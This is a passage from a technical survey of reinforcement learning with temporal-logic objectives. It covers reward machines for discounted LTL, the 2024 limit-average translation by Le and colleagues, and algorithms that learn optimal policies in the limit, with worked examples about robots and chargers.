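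The discounted sum is $\frac13(\lambda+\lambda^2+\cdots) = 2/3$, which is the value of the formula.

The machine is finite only if $\zeta$ takes finitely many values. Each component eventually gives a constant reward of either 0 or $1-\lambda$ per step. If both give the same reward, any nonzero $\zeta$ grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$ per step until the machine drops a component. If their rewards differ, $\zeta$ moves steadily in one direction until the machine drops a component. This argument requires a common discount factor, because with two factors the components' possible future rewards would shrink at different rates, and no single rescaling would work for both.

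For $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\varphi$, the machine starts a new copy of the machine for $\varphi$ at every step and takes the largest total, dropping copies whose total can no longer be the largest. It stops adding copies once they would start too late to affect the result. The construction for "until" uses the same idea twice, taking minima inside a maximum.

The machine depends only on the formula and $\lambda$, so it is an abstract reward machine that works in every MDP with the same propositions. Its discounted reward equals the formula's value on every run, so every policy's expected reward equals its expected formula value, whatever the transition probabilities. The translation therefore preserves optimality and is robust. A learner can run the machine alongside the MDP and use any algorithm for discounted rewards.

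### How large the machine is

The paper proves that the machine is finite but gives no bound on its size, which can depend heavily on details of the construction. For $\mathsf{F}_\lambda p$, two states are enough, with a machine that gives reward 0 until $p$ first holds and $1-\lambda$ from then on. The general construction produces six states for $\lambda = 2/3$ and more than $10^{20}$ for $\lambda = 0.99$, because it records at which of dozens of steps $p$ held. Alur and colleagues mention an optimisation that removes copies which are in the same state as a copy with a higher total, and this reduces the count for $\lambda = 0.99$ to 139.

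Other formulas require a large machine. The best policy for $\mathsf{G}_\lambda p \wedge \mathsf{F}_\lambda\neg p$ has to leave after exactly 69 steps when $\lambda = 0.99$. A reward machine with fewer than 69 states would repeat a state before then, so a policy that used the machine as its memory could not count to 69. The machine therefore needs at least 69 states, and at least 693 for $\lambda = 0.999$. In general, the required number of states grows in proportion to $1/(1-\lambda)$, even though only $\lambda$ changes in the formula.

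### What the user gives up

The 2023 paper compares four kinds of objective. Reward machines with discounted sums have optimal policies with finite memory, algorithms that compute them when the MDP is known, and PAC learning algorithms when it is not. LTL has the first two properties but no PAC algorithm. General discounted LTL has a PAC algorithm, but its optimal policies may need infinite memory, and exact synthesis is an open problem. The fragment of discounted LTL with one discount factor has all three properties, like reward machines.

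Because the fragment translates exactly into discounted rewards, it cannot also agree with LTL in every MDP. If some $\lambda$ made $\mathsf{F}_\lambda b$ and $\mathsf{F}b$ agree on the best policies for all transition probabilities, the translation would give a discounted reward faithful to reachability, which the 2021 theorem rules out. In the earlier choice between gambling and waiting, for example, the threshold for $\lambda$ under $\mathsf{F}_\lambda b$ is the same as the threshold for $\gamma$ under the discounted reward.

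Taking the smaller of two values causes another disagreement with LTL. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the patrol that recharges every ten steps scores 0.914 because of its first wait of nine steps. A robot that follows the same schedule up to step 249 and then never recharges again also scores 0.914, although LTL gives the first robot 1 and the second 0. The later failure alone would give 0.919, which is higher, so it doesn't affect the minimum.

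Discounted LTL distinguishes "infinitely often $p$" from "eventually always $p$". If $p$ holds at every other step, starting with the first, the two formulas score 0.99 and 0.01 respectively with $\lambda = 0.99$. A fixed time limit, with a version of LTL for finite runs, would be a simpler way to make learning possible, but both formulas would then mean that $p$ holds at the last step. Discounted LTL changes the LTL objective to obtain a finite-time guarantee, which the limit-average translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* cannot have because it keeps that objective.

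A single discount factor also imposes a single time scale on the whole formula. Suppose a robot should recharge about every 50 steps and keep doing so for 100,000 steps. With $\lambda = 0.99$, failures after the first few hundred steps barely affect the formula's value. With $\lambda = 0.99999$, they do affect it, but a robot that recharges every 1,000 steps then scores 0.990, barely below the 0.9995 for one that recharges every 50. The user could instead write $\mathsf{G}_{0.99999}\mathsf{F}_{0.99}\,\mathit{charger}$, which gives the first robot a score of nearly 0 and the second 0.61. But this formula has two discount factors, so the exact translation into a reward machine does not apply.

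## A translation that works: limit-average reward machines, 2024

Discounted LTL gets its learning guarantee by changing the objective. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by Xuan-Bach Le, Dominik Wagner, Leon Witzman, Alexander Rabinovich and Luke Ong (NeurIPS 2024), keeps the objective and gives the reward more memory. Its main theorem is that every omega-regular objective has an optimality-preserving translation to a reward machine with limit-average rewards, which answers Open Problem 1 of Alur and colleagues affirmatively. The machine records the transitions that occur during a run and bases its rewards on that record, without using the transition probabilities or even their support.

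### Why the reward needs memory

Le and colleagues begin with a case where a reward without memory fails. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, action $a$ keeps the car there and action $b$ takes it to the station. At the station, $b$ takes it back to the road. All transitions are deterministic. Labels belong to transitions instead of states, and only the move from the road to the station carries the label $p$. The objective is therefore $\neg p\;\mathsf{U}\;(p \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{G}\,\neg p)$.

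Proposition 4 of Le and colleagues states that no reward function $R(s,a,s')$ is faithful to this objective under the limit average, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. Suppose one were faithful. Some policy maximises the reward, and because the reward is faithful, that policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. The car then visits the station once and eventually stays on the road forever, so its long-run average is $R(\mathit{road}, a, \mathit{road})$. A car that never leaves the road has the same average, so it also maximises the reward. But it never visits the station, which contradicts the assumption that the reward is faithful.

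Discounting the rewards instead of averaging them would not help, because a reward function without memory always has an optimal memoryless policy in both cases. On the road, a memoryless policy either never chooses $b$ or chooses it with the same positive probability at every step, in which case the car keeps returning to the station. Either way, the policy satisfies the objective with probability 0.

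The petrol-station objective needs memory because it depends on how often something has happened so far. Proposition 19 of the same paper shows that "infinitely often at a charger" can need memory too, even though it does not depend on any finite part of the past. Suppose a robot can either gamble or wait. Gambling takes it to a charger forever with probability $p$ and otherwise to a dead end. Waiting takes it to a second charger with probability $q$ at each step, and from there back to the waiting place. If $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, only the gamble satisfies the objective, so a step at the first charger must earn more than a step of waiting. If $p$ is instead slightly below 1 and $q$ slightly above 0, the two averages hardly change, so the gamble still earns more, although waiting now satisfies the objective with probability 1. Unlike Proposition 4, this argument needs $P$ to be unknown, because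 a designer who knew that $q$ was positive could reward waiting.

### A machine for a known support

Suppose for now that the translation is given the support of $P$, but not the size of the probabilities. Le and colleagues show that a reward machine can fail if it follows the objective's Rabin automaton and gives a reward of 1 whenever the product state lies in an accepting end component. Their counterexample is a product MDP with two states, where the objective is to visit $s_1$ infinitely often. In $s_0$, action $b$ stays put and action $a$ leads to $s_1$. In $s_1$, action $a$ leads back to $s_0$. The two states together form an accepting end component, so the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent that always takes $b$ therefore gets the highest possible average reward without ever reaching $s_1$.

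The remedy is to give reward only for accepting simple end components, which are accepting end components with exactly one action for each state. The two-state example has only one, with action $a$ in both states. An agent that stays in such a component visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1, and so satisfies the objective.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one, which Le and colleagues prove by removing surplus actions one at a time. Another way to find one is to pick an accepting state in the component and keep only one action in each state. In the accepting state, keep any action. In every other state, keep one that has a positive probability of bringing the agent a step closer to the accepting state. The states now reachable from the accepting state form an accepting simple end component. The highest satisfaction probability therefore equals the highest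 probability of reaching one of these simple components.

The translation lists simple components $C_1, \ldots, C_n$ that together cover every product state that lies in any simple component. At most $|S||Q|$ components are needed. If a state lies in several, the lowest-numbered one determines the action the machine prescribes there. Let $T$ be the set of covered states and $\alpha(s,q)$ the prescribed action. The machine's states are the automaton's states and one extra state $\bot$, which means the agent has disobeyed. The table gives the machine's reward and next state when the agent makes the move $(s,a,s')$ while the machine is in state $u$, where $\lambda(s,a,s')$ is the label of the transition and $\delta$ is the automaton's update.

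| Situation | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ is $\bot$ | 0 | $\bot$ |
| $u$ is an automaton state and $(s,u)$ lies outside $T$ | 0 | $\delta(u,\lambda(s,a,s'))$ |
| $(s,u)$ lies in $T$ and $a$ is the prescribed action $\alpha(s,u)$ | 1 | $\delta(u,\lambda(s,a,s'))$ |
| $(s,u)$ lies in $T$ and $a$ is any other action | 1 | $\bot$ |

An agent that deviates from the prescribed action receives a reward of 0 from the next step onward. It still receives 1 for the step on which it deviates, but a single step doesn't affect a limit average.

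The numbering matters where components overlap. An agent that obeys the machine stays in its current component unless it enters a state that also belongs to a lower-numbered one, in which case it switches to that component. The number can only fall, so the agent eventually commits to one component.

By Theorem 9, for every $P$ with the given support, the policies that maximise this machine's limit-average reward also maximise the satisfaction probability. Le and colleagues do not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a list of components that covers every state that belongs to a simple component. They therefore give a second version that runs in polynomial time. It finds the maximal accepting end components by standard graph algorithms and picks one simple component inside each. An agent that enters a maximal component may receive no reward on the way to the simple one, but it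 can get there with probability 1, so its limit average is not reduced.

### Removing the assumption

Since sampling can never confirm the whole support, the machine in the general construction records the observed transitions itself. Its states are triples $(q, f, E)$, where $q$ is the automaton's state and $E$ is the set of product transitions that have occurred so far in the run. The flag $f$ is $\bot$ while the agent is under a penalty and $\top$ otherwise. Every run starts from $(q_0, \top, \emptyset)$.

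For each set $E$, the translation works out in advance which accepting simple end components would exist if $E$ were the whole support. Let $T_E$ be the states that they cover and $\alpha_E$ the actions that they prescribe. When the agent makes the move $(s,a,s')$, let $q' = \delta(q,\lambda(s,a,s'))$ be the automaton's next state and $e = ((s,q),a,(s',q'))$ the resulting product transition. The machine pays 1 if $f = \top$ and $(s,q)\in T_E$, and 0 otherwise. It then moves to

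$$\begin{cases} (q',\top,E\cup\{e\}) & \text{if } e\notin E,\\ (q',\bot,E) & \text{if } e\in E \text{ and } f=\bot,\\ (q',\bot,E) & \text{if } e\in E,\ f = \top,\ (s,q)\in T_E \text{ and } a\ne\alpha_E(s,q),\\ (q',\top,E) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A new transition thus always clears the penalty, and a repeated one never does.

For the petrol station, the automaton states $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ stand for no visit, one visit and more than one. A run that satisfies the objective looks like this:

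| Step | Move | New transition? | Automaton state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$, stay on the road | yes | $q_0$ | 0 |
| 1 | $b$, road to station | yes | $q_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | $b$, station to road | yes | $q_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | $a$, stay on the road | yes | $q_1$ | 0 |
| 4 onward | $a$, stay on the road | no | $q_1$ | 1 |

At step 3 the machine records that $a$ keeps the car on the road while the automaton stays in $q_1$. The road paired with $q_1$ is then an accepting simple end component, and the car receives a reward of 1 per step while it keeps taking $a$. If it later returns to the station, the automaton moves to $q_2$ and can never leave. No accepting component contains $q_2$, so every reward after that step is 0.

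The flag never changes in this example. To see its purpose, suppose a patrol robot must be at a charger infinitely often. From the hall, the near route leads to a charger and back, and on each trip the robot has a tiny chance of falling down the stairs. The far route leads to a second charger, where the robot can stay forever, but if the door on the way is shut, the robot returns to the hall.

| Step | Move | New transition? | Reward | Flag afterwards |
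|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far route, door shut | yes | 0 | $\top$ |
| 1 | near route to the first charger | yes | 0 | $\top$ |
| 2 | back to the hall | yes | 0 | $\top$ |
| 3 | far route, door shut | no | 1 | $\bot$ |
| 4 | far route, door open | yes | 0 | $\top$ |
| 5 | stay at the second charger | yes | 0 | $\top$ |
| 6 onward | stay at the second charger | no | 1 | $\top$ |

After step 2, the record contains a loop between the hall and the first charger, but no fall. The machine therefore wrongly treats the loop as an accepting component and prescribes the near route in the hall. At step 3 the robot rightly tries the far route again and gets the penalty, which the new transition at step 4 clears. If the penalty were permanent, as in the machine for a known support, a robot that satisfies the objective with probability 1 could earn an average of 0.

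The machine can also reward behaviour that later turns out to be bad. In the earlier corridor with a small risk at every step, a run without a violation so far looks like an accepting component for "always safe". The robot receives 1 per step there until the first violation and 0 forever after, so its limit average is correctly 0. The record can grow only finitely many times in a run, so the machine corrects itself only finitely many times. Rewards given before the last correction do not affect the limit average, though they would count in a discounted sum.

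The record has to contain transitions of the product, not only of the MDP. Suppose a robot has to press a button at least once and survive forever. Each press destroys the robot with a small probability and otherwise leaves it where it is, while standing still is safe. If the record contained only MDP transitions, then after one harmless press it would look as if the robot could keep pressing forever without harm. The machine might then prescribe pressing and penalise the robot for standing still. In the product, the harmless press is recorded under the automaton state "not yet pressed". The record for "pressed" starts empty, so if the robot only stands still from then on, that record never contains another action for the machine to prescribe.

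### Why the translation is faithful

The proof rests on Lemma 14 of Le and colleagues, which makes two claims about every MDP and every policy $\pi$. Here $J_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the limit-average reward from the machine and $J_\varphi$ the satisfaction probability:

1. $J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi) \le J_\varphi(\pi)$.
2. Some policy $\pi'$ has $J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi') \ge J_\varphi(\pi)$.

For claim 1, once a run has made its last new transition, the flag can change from $\top$ to $\bot$ but not back. An agent in good standing inside $T_E$ stays there for as long as it obeys, because leaving the recorded components would require a new transition. Every run therefore has a limit average of 0 or 1, and $J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)$ is the probability that the limit average is 1.

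In a run with average reward 1, the agent commits to one component $C$ that is simple and accepting according to the final record. The recorded transitions connect all the states of $C$, so the agent visits each of them infinitely often. If the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, then with probability 1 each possible outcome occurs at some point. So with probability 1, the record of $C$ is complete and no real transition out of $C$ is missing, which means that $C$ is a real accepting component and the run satisfies the objective.

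For claim 2, let $\pi'$ copy $\pi$ until the product first enters a state that lies in some real accepting simple end component. Then $\pi'$ picks one such component $C$ containing this state and takes $C$'s actions forever. (The published proof has $\pi'$ follow the numbered list instead, but the idea is the same.) The agent has not visited any state of $C$ before the switch, so its first move inside $C$ is a new transition and clears any earlier penalty. With probability 1, the machine has recorded all transitions of $C$ after finitely many steps. It has recorded no other actions in $C$'s states, so it has no other component to prescribe there, and $\pi'$ earns 1 per step from then on.

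With probability 1, a run that satisfies the objective enters a real accepting simple end component. The policy $\pi'$ reaches one with the same probability as $\pi$, so its limit average is at least $J_\varphi(\pi)$. A learner would have to know the real support to compute $\pi'$, but the proof only requires that such a policy exists.

Together, the two claims imply that the highest limit average and the highest satisfaction probability are the same number $V$. If a policy $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the reward, then

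$$J_\varphi(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi) \;\ge\; V - \varepsilon,$$

so it is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the objective. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is Theorem 12, the optimality-preserving translation. For positive $\varepsilon$, it shows that the translation is robust. The definition of a robust reduction lets the required accuracy for the reward depend on the transition probabilities, but here the same $\varepsilon$ works for all of them.

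The sink construction needs a threshold for $\zeta$ because it can overstate a policy's satisfaction probability. The 2024 machine has no parameter to choose and never overstates this probability. It may undervalue a good policy that departs from the prescribed actions, but some optimal policy always receives its full value.

### How the theorem fits with the earlier impossibilities

The theorem about discounted rewards holds even for rewards with unlimited memory, so the 2024 translation needs both memory and the limit average.

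Alur and colleagues' theorem about "infinitely often $b$" covers limit averages, but only for a single abstract machine that has to work in every MDP. Le and colleagues point out that their own 2024 machine reads states and actions as well as labels. It is also specific to one set of states and actions, and both differences are important. In the earlier five-state patrol example, even a label-only machine tailored to the MDP fails. The 2024 machine succeeds because it can distinguish the corridor from the dead end, although neither has a label.

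The translation also works from any deterministic Rabin automaton, although Hahn and colleagues proved in 2022 that some of these automata have no faithful memoryless reward. Their proof combines two accepting loops into a rejecting one. The 2024 machine prescribes a single action in each product state where the agent could choose between the loops, and it records any departure from that action. As a result, an agent that alternates forever between the loops eventually earns nothing.

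Theorem 8 of Alur and colleagues rules out robust reductions from safety only when the target objective is also robust. Limit-average rewards are not robust, so the theorem doesn't apply to this translation or to the simple limit-average machine for safety.

Alur and colleagues posed Open Problem 1 for reward machines whose memory reads only the next state of the MDP, while the 2024 machine must also record actions. A learner can remove this difference by including its last action in the state, but Theorem 12 alone does not show that machines that read only the next state are enough without that addition.

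The theorem also answers a question from Alur and colleagues, although Le and colleagues do not list this among their results. In Open Problem 2, Alur and colleagues ask whether a learner can reduce LTL to a reward by enlarging the MDP in a way that the learner can simulate without knowing $P$. For limit averages the answer is yes, because combining the MDP with the 2024 machine gives such an enlargement, with an ordinary limit-average reward function that assigns one reward to each transition.

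### The size of the machine

With a known support, the machine has $|Q|+1$ states, one more than the automaton. Without it, the number of triples $(q,f,E)$ is

$$2\,|Q|\cdot 2^{\,|S|^2|Q|^2|A|},$$

because $E$ can be any set of product transitions. The petrol-station problem has 2 states, 2 actions and 3 automaton states. The product then has 6 states and $6 \times 2 \times 6 = 72$ conceivable transitions, which gives $6 \times 2^{72}$ triples.

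Most of these triples can never occur. The automaton is deterministic, so the move $(s,a,s')$ and the state $q$ determine $q'$, and only 24 of the 72 transitions are consistent with the automaton. In the MDP, the car can make only 8 product transitions, and it can discover them only in certain orders.

| Petrol-station problem | Machine states |
|---|---|
| Support known | 4 |
| All triples $(q,f,E)$ | $6\times 2^{72}$, about $2.8\times 10^{22}$ |
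| Only transitions consistent with the automaton | $6\times 2^{24}$, about 100 million |
| Triples that can arise in the actual MDP | 28 |

A program that creates machine states only when they arise would therefore handle this problem easily, but it would have trouble with MDPs in which the agent can explore in many different orders. Suppose a hall has 30 doors, each leading to a room from which the robot returns to the hall. The robot can try any selection of doors before it does anything else, and this alone produces $2^{30}$ records, or more than a billion.

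Many objectives don't need the record at all. For the petrol station, a three-state machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. It reads only labels and is faithful for every $P$, as are similar machines for all Boolean combinations of reachability and safety. The record is useful for objectives such as "infinitely often", where the machine has to determine whether the agent's current behaviour can keep producing the right events. Le and colleagues conjecture that the size they achieve with a known support is minimal. They prove no lower bound for the general case, so a much smaller general translation may exist.

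The machine also makes learning harder because its record never shrinks during a run, so the agent cannot return to a machine state with a smaller record. The MDP combined with the machine is therefore not communicating once the machine has recorded anything, even if the agent can get from any state of the original MDP to any other. Kazemi and colleagues note that convergence proofs for model-free average-reward algorithms typically require a communicating MDP. A reset action like the one in their translation would not help, because forgetting the record would bring back penalties and rewards that the machine had already corrected. Le and colleagues therefore supply an algorithm without this requirement in the same paper.

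When the simulator returns to the initial state, the machine starts again with an empty record. Even a learner that has seen every transition many times in earlier runs gets no reward in a new run until the machine has recorded a whole component again. Resetting the record doesn't change any limit average, but the learner has to learn a separate value for the same environment state for each record the machine can hold when the learner arrives there.

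### Is it still a scalar reward?

The machine meets the formal definition of an ordinary reward machine. It has finitely many states, gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, and does not depend on $P$. A program can construct it from the formula, the labels, and the lists of states and actions, so the user writes only the formula.

But a scalar reward is attractive partly because the learner receives only a number and needs no information about its source. Here the reward is computed from a map of the environment and an analysis of which loops on the map satisfy the objective. The learner also has to observe the map. Otherwise the same action in the same state would earn 1 in one part of the run and 0 in another, with no difference the learner could observe, and standard algorithms would not work. The combined state $(s,q,f,E)$ therefore contains everything that a model-based learner would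 store about the support.

The machine does part of the planning. Palasamudram and colleagues note that in a known MDP, graph algorithms can take sub-quadratic time to find the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1. The 2024 machine does essentially this graph analysis on its record and leaves the learner to find the best way to a good component. This makes it more useful than a reward that gives 1 for following a precomputed optimal policy, which would leave the learner nothing to learn. But a learner that already stores the map could do the graph analysis itself and directly maximise the probability of reaching a good component, without a reward machine.

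Le and colleagues justify the translation by arguing that average reward is much more widely studied, so future progress on it would carry over to LTL at once. The benefit depends on whether that progress extends to MDPs as large and as far from communicating as those the translation produces. The paper reports no experiments, and in 2026 Palasamudram and colleagues still described the approach as theoretical and unimplemented. Its firmest contribution is showing that finite memory and a limit average are enough to express every omega-regular objective without knowledge of the transition probabilities, provided that the memory can hold a map of the MDP.

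## Learning optimal policies in the limit, 2024–2026

No learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy for every LTL formula after a number of samples fixed in advance, but a learner that never stops can satisfy a weaker guarantee. It outputs a new policy after each stage, and with probability 1 the values of these policies converge to the optimal value. Under a stronger version of this guarantee, every policy from some stage onward is exactly optimal. The user cannot tell from either version when that stage has come. Alur and colleagues asked in Open Problem 4 whether any algorithm can learn LTL objectives in the limit. Le and colleagues gave one in 2024, and two papers from 2026 show how to learn reachability objectives in the limit without average rewards.

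### Discounted problems with growing discount factors

The translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* leaves the learner with a limit-average problem on an MDP that is generally not communicating, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply. Le and colleagues therefore replace the limit-average problem with a sequence of discounted ones. At stage $k$, the learner runs any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with

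$$\gamma_k = 1-\frac1k, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \frac1k, \qquad \eta_k = \frac1{k^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the acceptable error and $\eta_k$ the acceptable probability of failure. It then outputs the memoryless policy that the algorithm returns.

The method works because the discounted sum of a memoryless policy, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, converges to the policy's limit average as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If one policy's average is lower than another's by $\Delta$, its discounted sum is therefore lower by about $\Delta/(1-\gamma_k) = \Delta k$, which grows without bound. For example, in the choice between gambling and waiting, suppose the gamble succeeds with probability 0.5, waiting reaches the goal with probability 0.01 per step, and the agent receives 1 per step once it has reached the goal.

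| Stage $k$ | $\gamma_k$ | Gambling | Waiting | Lead of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.8 | $-4.2$ |
| 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 49.7 | $-0.3$ |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 500 | 909 | 409 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 5,000 | 9,901 | 4,901 |

The two actions tie at stage 101, and every successful stage from 102 onward returns waiting. The allowed failure probabilities, $1/k^2$ at stage $k$, add up to less than 0.01 from stage 102 onward, so the learner probably never outputs the gamble again. Over all stages they add up to about 1.64, which bounds the expected number of failures, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Failure probabilities of $1/k$ would not ensure this, because their sum is infinite.

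The general result of Le and colleagues, Theorem 16, is that with probability 1 every policy from some stage onward is exactly optimal for the limit average. The proof uses the fact that a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap $\Delta$ between the best average and the best average among suboptimal policies. Eventually all the rescaled discounted sums are within $\Delta/4$ of the corresponding averages, and then any policy that is good enough for the discounted problem must be optimal for the average. Theorem 18 extends this result to LTL through the reward machine.

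The published proof treats the set of all memoryless policies as finite, but only the set of deterministic ones is. The restriction to deterministic policies is necessary, because a randomised policy that takes a wrong action with a tiny probability can meet the accuracy requirement at every stage without ever being optimal. The error $\varepsilon_k$ does not need to shrink; a fixed error of 1 would be enough, because the advantage of the better policies grows past any constant.

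Le and colleagues believe theirs is the first convergence proof for average rewards that assumes nothing about how the MDP's states are connected. They credit an earlier, informal argument to Brafman and Tennenholtz, who suggested in 2003 that a learner could guess ever larger mixing times (roughly, how long a policy's average reward takes to settle). This method gives policies within a fixed error of optimal. It is unclear how it could reach exact optimality, because the mixing time depends on the error, so the learner would have to change both together.

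### Blackwell optimality and a sufficient discount factor

A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some $\bar\gamma < 1$ such that it maximises the discounted sum for every discount factor in $[\bar\gamma, 1)$. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962, and every finite MDP has a memoryless Blackwell optimal policy. Such a policy also maximises the limit average, because a policy with a higher average would have a higher discounted sum for discount factors close enough to 1. But a policy that maximises the limit average may not be Blackwell optimal. For example, a robot that wastes its first 1,000 steps and then behaves perfectly may have the best possible average, but its discounted sum is lower than that of a robot that starts at once.

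In the example, waiting is Blackwell optimal with $\bar\gamma = 1/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the probability of reaching the goal at each step. A user who knew $\bar\gamma$ could solve one discounted problem instead of a sequence. In 2023, Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik derived a general upper bound on $\bar\gamma$ for a known MDP. The bound depends on the number of states and the size of the integers needed to write down the probabilities and rewards. It exists because the difference between two policies' discounted sums is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, and the numerator cannot have a root arbitrarily close to 1 (other than 1 itself) if its degree and coefficients are limited. In the example, if $q$ is a positive fraction with denominator 1,000, it is at least 0.001, so any $\gamma$ above $1000/1001$ is large enough.

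A learner has no such limit on the denominators. In the example, the two actions tie at stage $1 + 1/q$, which is stage 1,001 for $q = 0.001$ and stage 1,000,001 for $q = 0.000001$. The method avoids the impossibility theorem for a single discounted reward because its discount factors eventually pass every such threshold.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, learn reachability directly. A known lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the nonzero transition probabilities would make PAC learning possible, but their learner has none, so it guesses. At stage $k$, the guess $p_k$, the acceptable error $\varepsilon_k$ and the acceptable failure probability are all $2^{-k}$. Each stage has three steps:

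1. Simulate $N_k$ runs and count the transitions. The learner takes an action that looks best so far with probability $1-\mu$, and a random one with probability $\mu$.
2. Use the counts to find end components, and collapse each of them into a single state.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target from each state, and output a policy whose actions have the highest upper bounds.

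To compute the bounds, the learner subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency. Suppose the near route has led to the charger 900 times and down the stairs 100 times, and the learner accepts an error probability of 0.01 for each estimate. The margin is then 0.051, so the learner assigns a probability of 0.849 to the charger and 0.049 to the stairs. The remaining 0.103 could belong to either, so the bounds for the near route are 0.849 and 0.951.

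The learner uses the guess $p_k$ in place of a known $p_{\min}$ to set how many samples without an exit are enough to call a region closed. Suppose the door on the far route opens with probability 0.01 and the learner requires 99.9% confidence before it treats the route as closed. At stage 3 the guess is 1/8, so 52 failed attempts are enough. The door stays shut for all 52 attempts with probability 0.59, in which case the learner wrongly settles for the near route. At stage 7 the guess is 1/128, which is below the true probability. The learner now needs 881 failed attempts, and the door stays shut for all of them with probability about 0.0001.

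Once the guess is low enough, each stage yields a policy within $\varepsilon_k$ of optimal, except with probability $2^{-k}$. In the example, the two routes' probabilities of success differ by 0.1. From stage 4 onward $\varepsilon_k$ is below 0.1, so any deterministic memoryless policy within $\varepsilon_k$ of optimal is optimal. The learner therefore outputs the far route at every stage from 7 onward, except with probability at most $2^{-6}$, or about 0.016.

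The theorem guarantees only that a sufficient $N_k$ exists, and it can be enormous. The proof's lower bound on the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one run is $(\mu p_k/|A|)^{|S|}$. With ten states, two actions, $\mu = 0.1$ and $p_k = 1/128$, this is about $10^{-34}$.

Palasamudram and colleagues also bound the gap between policies. Assume that all probabilities are fractions, and let $D$ be the largest common denominator that any state-action pair needs. The values of two deterministic memoryless policies are then either equal or differ by at least

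$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\;2^{-2|S|}.$$

Each value is a ratio of two determinants of integer matrices, and the proof bounds the denominator. It assumes that every policy eventually ends the run. For the robot whose far door opens with probability 0.2, $D$ is 10 and the bound is about $4\times10^{-18}$, while the actual gap is 0.1. A user who relied on the bound would wait until stage 58 instead of stage 4.

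### Which guarantee came first

In their ICML paper, Palasamudram and colleagues present exact optimality after a finite stage as stronger than any earlier guarantee, and write that Le and colleagues prove only that the policies' values get arbitrarily close to the optimum. This is a mistake, since Theorem 16 of the 2024 paper by Le and colleagues already states exact optimality from some stage onward. The two guarantees are equally strong, and both proofs rely on a positive gap between finitely many policies.

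A second criticism is that the discount factors of the 2024 algorithm have no connection to the structure of the MDP, so its analysis cannot explain when optimal policies appear. For reachability, a short calculation supplies the connection. Pay 1 per step once the agent has reached the target, and let $D_\pi$ be an optimal policy's expected conditional distance, the average length of its successful runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, discounting at stage $k$ lowers that policy's value by at most $D_\pi/k$, and it never raises the value of any policy. Every successful stage therefore returns an optimal policy as soon as

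$$\frac{D_\pi}{k}+\frac1{k^2}<\Delta .$$

For the door that opens with probability 0.01, $D_\pi$ is 100 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, so this holds from stage 1,001. The direct method, the explicit lower bound on the gap and the implementation are new in the 2026 paper.

### Tests on nine benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues tested the implementation on nine models from the standard Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The policies' success probabilities settled at a median of stage 2. The slowest benchmark, Pacman, took seven stages. On Dining Philosophers, the policy settled at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

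The tests are weak evidence for the theorem because the implementation departs from the algorithm. It replaces the required $N_k$ with a number that grows only quadratically in $k$, and it ends a run when the agent has seen no new state for $|S|^2$ steps. At stage 2, the guessed minimum probability, the acceptable error and the acceptable failure probability are all 1/4, so the theory guarantees very little. The early success shows that good policies in these models can be easy to find long before the learner could guarantee that they are good.

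A bad policy would also be hard to detect on most of the models. The optimal success probability is 1 in six of them and almost 0 in a seventh. In the other two, Pacman and CSMA, the learned policies succeeded with measured probabilities of 0.54 and 0.49, compared with optimal values of 0.55 and 0.50.

### Q-learning without a discount factor

Also in 2026, Chang and Bansal presented a learner that keeps no estimates of the transition probabilities. Quasar is Q-learning with the discount factor removed. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of all other final states at 0. Whenever action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, it updates

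$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ can be 1 divided by the number of times the learner has tried $a$ in $s$.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because each exact update shrinks the largest error by the factor $\gamma$. Without discounting, this argument fails, and Chang and Bansal replace it with one about time. Let $T_s$ be the longest expected time, over all policies, until a run from $s$ reaches a final state. One step uses up one unit of this time, so the expected remaining time after any action is at most $T_s - 1$. Now measure the error in each state as a multiple of $T_s$. If all successor states have errors of at most $e\,T_{s'}$, the updated error in $s$ is at most $e\,(T_s-1)$. An exact update therefore shrinks the largest weighted error by at least the factor

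$$\beta = 1-\frac{1}{\max_s T_s}.$$

For the robot, $T_s$ in the hall is 5 if the door opens with probability 0.2, which gives $\beta = 0.8$. If that probability is 0.01, $T_s$ is 100 and $\beta$ is 0.99. The learner doesn't need these numbers, which appear only in the proof. The learner's updates use one random successor instead of the exact average, but this noise averages out if the learner keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

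The estimates therefore converge to the true values with probability 1. Once every error is less than half the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a suboptimal action, the policy that takes the actions with the highest estimated values is exactly optimal.

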